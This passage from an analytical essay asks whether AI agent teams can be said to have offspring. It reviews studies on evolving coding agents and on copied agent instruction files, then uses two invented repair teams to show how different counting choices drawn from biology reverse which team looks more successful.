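Two files may also resemble each other because the same program drafted both. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined the main instruction files in 5,998 popular repositories and found that 11.5 per cent contained the opening line that Claude Code's setup command writes. The common source of these files is that command, not another project's file.

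Siblings can resemble each other more than they resemble their parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found this pattern in the metadata of models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and suggests that changes from one generation to the next often go in the same direction. Users of the repair template might similarly all make their reviewers stricter. Someone who guessed parentage from resemblance would then match the thirty teams with one another and overlook the original.

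### Group-Evolving Agents

In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) call a group of agents the fundamental unit of evolution. If they are right, their experiment would be the clearest example so far of one group of agents descending from another.

Their system keeps an archive of the working agents it has produced. An agent here is the program around a language model, including its tools and its way of working through a task. In each round, the system gives every agent in the archive a score:

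score = performance × √novelty

Performance is the agent's success on coding tasks. Novelty is high if the agent solves different tasks from the four agents most similar to it. For example, an agent with a performance of 0.6 and a novelty of 0.25 scores 0.30, while one with a performance of 0.5 and a novelty of 0.49 scores 0.35.

The two agents with the highest scores become the parents. The system pools their records, which include past changes to their code, each agent's attempt at a task it failed, and the logs of that attempt. A model reads the pooled records and suggests improvements to each parent. The system applies these to that parent's code, producing one new agent per parent.

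The baseline follows an earlier system, the Darwin Gödel Machine. In each round, one parent learns only from its own records and produces one new agent. Weng and colleagues ran the baseline for twice as many rounds so that both methods produced the same number of agents. They tested the agents on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

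| | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 38.2% |
| Baseline | 56.7% | 68.3% |
| Group-Evolving Agents | 71.0% | 88.3% |
| Agent designed by people | 71.8% | 52.0% |

The comparison with the baseline is more informative because both methods used the same models. The human-designed agents ran on GPT-5 and the evolved agents ran on Claude models, so the differences between them may come partly from the models.

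These results suggest that agents improve faster when they learn from one another. They don't show that groups have offspring groups, because the system chooses parents one by one. Suppose agents 12 and 15 produce agents 31 and 32. The new agents enter the archive separately, and in the next round the system ranks the whole archive again. It might pair agent 31 with agent 8 and never choose agent 32. The system doesn't score pairs or keep them together, so the groups dissolve after each round and leave no group lineages, like the beetles that feed together on a leaf and separate before they mate.

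Pairs also hardly differ in how many agents they produce, since each yields two per round unless one fails a basic check. To get lineages of groups, the system would have to score pairs as pairs, store them together and let some pairs produce more new pairs than others. The researchers told VentureBeat that users would deploy a single evolved agent, not a group.

The experiment is better evidence that an *agent* can have several parents. Each new agent starts from one parent's code, but the other parent's records influence how the system changes that code. The best agent drew on 17 earlier agents and had 8 of the 9 tools that Weng and colleagues identified as important. The best baseline agent drew on 9 earlier agents and had 5 of those tools.

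Another of their experiments comes close to the causal test. They put a bug into an agent's program and paired the agent with a healthy one. Over five trials, the system repaired the bug in an average of 1.4 rounds, while the faulty agent took 5 rounds without help in the baseline. The healthy partner greatly changed the faulty agent's successors, although most of their code didn't come from it.

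### What studies of public repositories trace

Developers often copy skills. In *GitSkills*, Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,797,117 skill files from 282,200 public repositories and found that 50.5 per cent were exact copies of another file in the collection. They chose one file to represent each group of identical files, but they don't assume it was the original, and they leave open which file was copied from which. Seddik took up that question by adding dates to their data, and found that one skill, a set of guidelines for web design, had reached 972 repositories over 12 generations of copying.

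Whole instruction files for a project seem to spread much less. Zarzycki found that only 1.0 per cent of instruction sets nearly duplicated another owner's file, and 3.4 per cent shared a paragraph with the files of at least two other owners. Developers had edited 81.8 per cent of the sets since creating them. Smaller pieces may spread more easily. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) found that 28.70 per cent of lines in rules for the coding tool Cursor were duplicates, some of them from shared template collections. The percentages for files and lines are hard to compare, since two developers are more likely to write the same line independently than the same file.

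Some studies remove the copies we would want to trace. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) kept one copy of each of 138,133 skills, which works for studying their contents but discards the record of who copied them.

None of these studies traces descent between whole teams. Seddik comes closest to following sets of files, because developers usually copied skills in bundles or whole catalogues rather than one at a time. But a bundle has no assigned roles or rules for passing work between agents, and one agent could use every skill in it.

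Other studies count subagent definition files, which are closer to the repair team's role files. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found 450 such definitions in 131 repositories, with a median of two per repository. None of the repositories stored the subagents' memory files, so anyone who copied these subagents would get their instructions but not their memory. *AgentTorrent* (Baltes, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) later found 2,713 definitions in 651 repositories. Its dataset links files within a repository, but it excludes forks and doesn't track copying between repositories.

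To trace whole teams, researchers would have to treat the role files and the rules for passing work as one set, date each copy of the set, and check whether later copies include edits made by that copy's owner. Dates alone might again lead them to a catalogue instead of the team the files came from. Tracing would be easier if the software that starts a team from public files also recorded where it got them.

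## One copying history counted under each view

An investigator who knew exactly who had copied whom would still have to decide which copies to count. Botanists face the same decision, and *Plant individuality* (Clarke, 2012) gives the example of the waterweed *Hydrilla verticillata*. It can't set seed in Florida, because every plant there is female, but it spreads by tubers and buds and has choked waterways throughout the state. Its fitness would be zero if a botanist counted only sexually produced offspring, but high if they counted every new plant.

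### Two teams over one year

A and B are invented teams that repair software. Each has five agents, as does every team that comes from them. The first table lists what happened to them in one year.

| During the year | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Forks by the owner | 4 | 6 |
| Teams that users started from a template | 30 | 0 |
| Copies by outside developers | 2 | 1 |
| Sub-teams that shut down after their task | 200 | 15 |
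| Sub-teams that kept running | 0 | 5 |

A's owner made the template from A's files. The outside developers copied each team's own files, not the template. B's owner founded each of the five lasting sub-teams by moving one running agent, with its memory, out of B and giving the sub-team a copy of B's configuration. For each sub-team, the service started four new agents to join the moved agent and one to replace it in B. These sub-teams have permission to found others from their own files, so they pass the three-part test for sub-teams. All the forks, template teams and outside copies were still running at the end of the year, and nobody had copied them yet.

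| What we count | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring teams, if copied teams are scaffolded reproducers and the template is the parent of the thirty | 6 | 12 | B |
| The same, if A is the parent of the thirty | 36 | 12 | A |
| Offspring teams, if only configurations have descendants | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Copied configurations that founded lasting teams | 36 | 12 | A |
| Offspring teams that began with a part of the parent and then developed | 0 | 5 | B |
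| New agents in lasting teams | 180 | 55 | A |
| Offspring and temporary sub-teams, if the template is the parent | 206 | 27 | A |
| Offspring and temporary sub-teams, if A is the parent | 236 | 27 | A |

On the scaffolded view, B has twelve offspring: six forks, one outside copy and five lasting sub-teams. A has six offspring, counting its forks and outside copies, or thirty-six if the thirty template teams are also its offspring.

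### Choices that reverse the ranking

B has twice as many offspring as A if the template is the parent of the thirty teams, but a third as many if A is their parent. A passes the causal test of parentage either way, so the only disagreement is whether the thirty teams are A's children or grandchildren. An investigator who counted descendants of every generation would get 36 for A and 12 for B without having to settle that.

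She could also give A partial credit, perhaps because users rewrote much of the text. Clarke notes that botanists who count both seeds and new ramets usually weight them by how closely they are related to the parent. If the other offspring count in full, A draws level with B when each template team counts for a fifth of an offspring:

6 + 30 × 0.2 = 12

Adding the temporary sub-teams also reverses the ranking if the template is the parent, because A then goes from 6 to 206 and B only from 12 to 27. If A is the parent, A was already ahead, and only the totals change. In the first case, a temporary sub-team has to count for only about 3 per cent of a lasting team to bring A level:

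6 + 200 × 0.0324 ≈ 12 + 15 × 0.0324

Even this count may be too high. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, argues that offspring should count in proportion to their expected long-term contribution to later generations, which biologists call reproductive value. The cells of a tumour multiply fast, but their lines normally end when the body dies, so they have no reproductive value. Sub-teams that shut down without passing anything on to other teams have none either, so the 200 should not be counted.

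The case for keeping the sub-teams as indirect evidence of fitness is weaker. Clarke explains that demographers often use a plant's growth to estimate its fitness, since larger clones tend to produce more seed. But A set up ten times as many sub-teams as B, and A's owner still forked it less often.

B again scores higher than A under Griesemer's requirement that offspring start as parts of their parents, with five to A's zero. A's thirty-six working teams don't affect its score, which is like *Hydrilla*'s zero in that respect. B scores five only under the relaxed version of the requirement, which counts an agent that keeps its history as the same part of a team. Under the strict version, B would score zero too unless the agents had stayed on the same machines. B would also score zero if the five teams didn't develop.

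### Choices that change only the totals

Followers of Dawkins and Hull would say that neither team had offspring, but that 36 copies of A's files and 12 of B's founded lasting teams. They can include copies of copies because they are interested in how far the text has spread, so they have no reason to leave out the 30 that came through the template. (The template is also a copy, but nobody runs it as a team.) The numbers are the same on the scaffolded view with A as the parent, so the two camps would agree about which was more successful but disagree about whether a team or a set of files had succeeded.

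Counting agents instead of teams also puts A ahead. A's thirty-six new teams contain 180 new agents. B's twelve contain 60 agents, but five of those moved from B, leaving 55 new ones. A's lead therefore grows slightly, from 3 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1. Counting the five agents that filled the gaps in B would bring its figure back to 60, though they only restored B to its old size. A's lead again depends on including the teams that came from the template, because without them A has just 30 new agents.

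The two kinds of multilevel selection can give different rankings when groups differ in size. Gardner cites an example by the philosopher Samir Okasha, in which one group has twelve daughters in four groups of three and another has twelve in three groups of four. They tie if we count daughters, but the first is ahead if we count groups. *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* shows that the fitness of members and the fitness of groups must be equal in population models where the distribution of group sizes stabilizes. The distribution of agent team sizes need not stabilize. If B's twelve teams had twenty agents each, they would contain 235 new agents, and B would lead on agents but trail on teams.

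Counting agents also limits what an investigator can say about why a team did well. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* explains that in this kind of count, only the members have traits. An investigator could record that a reviewer was strict, but not the order in which agents pass work, because that order is a trait of the team.

Gardner raises a further problem for groups whose members belong to different classes, such as the queens and workers in an insect colony. The total reproductive success of such a group may be meaningless, because there may be no sensible way to combine the results for each class. One of his exceptions, which seems to fit A and B, is a group whose members do equally well relative to others of their class. Everyone who copied A copied all its files together, so its lead, coders, tester and reviewer spread equally. If hundreds of people had copied only A's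 reviewer, the reviewer would have done much better than the rest, and no single figure would describe the team's success.

### Thirty starts from the top of a gallery

Bourrat allows that groups can have offspring because of outside conditions, so someone who followed him could accept 36 and 12 as offspring counts. But it would still be unclear how much of A's lead was due to A rather than to those conditions.

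Suppose users found A's template at the top of a gallery list, and most of them chose it for that reason. Suppose also that any competent repair template would get about thirty starts in first place and three in tenth. In tenth place, A would have had nine offspring instead of thirty-six, fewer than B. If B's owner had published a template and the gallery had put it first, B would have had forty-two.

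The thirty teams are just as real if users chose them for a bad reason. But they are weak evidence of A's own fitness, because its success in the gallery didn't depend on its intrinsic character. Bourrat and colleagues define fitness as long-term reproductive output in a particular environment. We could say A is fitter than B in a gallery that always puts A first, but we couldn't expect A to keep its lead if the gallery changed the order.

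In the simulated music markets of *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets* (2014), ranking songs by past downloads let some lower-quality songs collect many downloads. It was also much more likely to turn an average song into a hit than a ranking that did more to promote good songs. Template users may behave differently from music listeners, but a gallery that sorts by popularity could similarly keep A in first place because of a few lucky early starts.

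A high position can also indicate quality. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) found that ranking songs by quality led to substantially more expected downloads than ranking them by popularity or at random. If the gallery tested the templates and put the best first, A's thirty starts would partly reflect how well it works. Its position would still exaggerate the difference between A and a template nearly as good.

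The effect of the gallery can also make a useful rule look harmful. Suppose B's reviewer insists on a new test with every repair, A's doesn't, and all their copies stay the same in this respect. One of the two parents has the rule, or 50 per cent, but only 12 of their 48 offspring have it, or 25 per cent. Gardner uses an equation by the geneticist George Price that gives the change due to selection as the covariance between a trait and relative reproductive success. Here the trait is 1 for B and 0 for A. Relative success is a team's number of offspring divided by the average, which is 24, so it is 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B:

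(1.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) / 2 − 0.5 = −0.25

If we leave out the template teams, the average is 9, and relative success is about 0.67 for A and 1.33 for B:

(0.67 × 0 + 1.33 × 1) / 2 − 0.5 ≈ +0.17

The rule's share then rises from 50 to about 67 per cent. A forecast of how common the rule will be next year has to include the thirty teams, regardless of their parent. But the first calculation doesn't show that the rule hinders teams from spreading.

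Gardner calls this sort of distortion a class effect. A neutral or slightly harmful gene can spread because its carriers happen to be well placed, without natural selection favouring it. He compares this to graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were less likely than men to get in overall, but not within individual departments, because they had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. He solves the problem by comparing individuals only with others in the same class, then combining the results. For templates, this would mean comparing those shown in the same position. The gallery could make this possible by showing its templates in a different random order to each user.

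### The records each count would need

Plant demographers mark off an area of forest and return at regular intervals. According to Clarke, they record which trees have appeared, which have died, and whether each new tree grew from seed or from an older tree. An investigator could similarly record when each team started and stopped, and how it came about.

For the scaffolded count, she would need to know which configuration and version each team's files came from, and whether anyone had run the copy. The owners' accounts would show the forks, and the platform could log the template starts. Outside copies are harder to find, because a developer may run one on another company's service without telling anyone. The two found for A and the one found for B are therefore minimums. If the template is the parent, six undiscovered copies of A would bring it level with B, but if A is the parent, B would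 need 24 to draw level with A.

She would need the template's history to decide whether A or the template is the parent, including which version of A's files it came from and any edits the owner made before publishing it. To account for any effect of the gallery's order on users' choices, she would also need the order in which each user saw the templates, including for users who looked at A's and chose another.

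To count copied configurations, an investigator would need the text and date of each copy, and evidence that someone ran it, to exclude backups. For Griesemer's count, she would need a log of each transfer showing that the agent kept its history and that B stopped running it. If B kept running the same agent, the owner copied it instead of moving it. A strict investigator would also need to know which machines stored the agent's data, and would have to follow the five teams for some months to see whether they developed.

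To count agents, she would need to know when each agent started and stopped, which team it belonged to, and whether it had moved. To count temporary sub-teams, she would need session logs, which may not be kept for the whole year. The logs should also show whether a sub-team founded another team before shutting down, because a sub-team that did so would have some reproductive value.

An investigator would be wise to trace single role files as well. Clarke shows that ignoring selection at a lower level can lead to false predictions about how common a trait will become. If developers were copying A's reviewer into other teams, an investigator who recorded only copies of whole teams would underestimate how far the reviewer's instructions were spreading.
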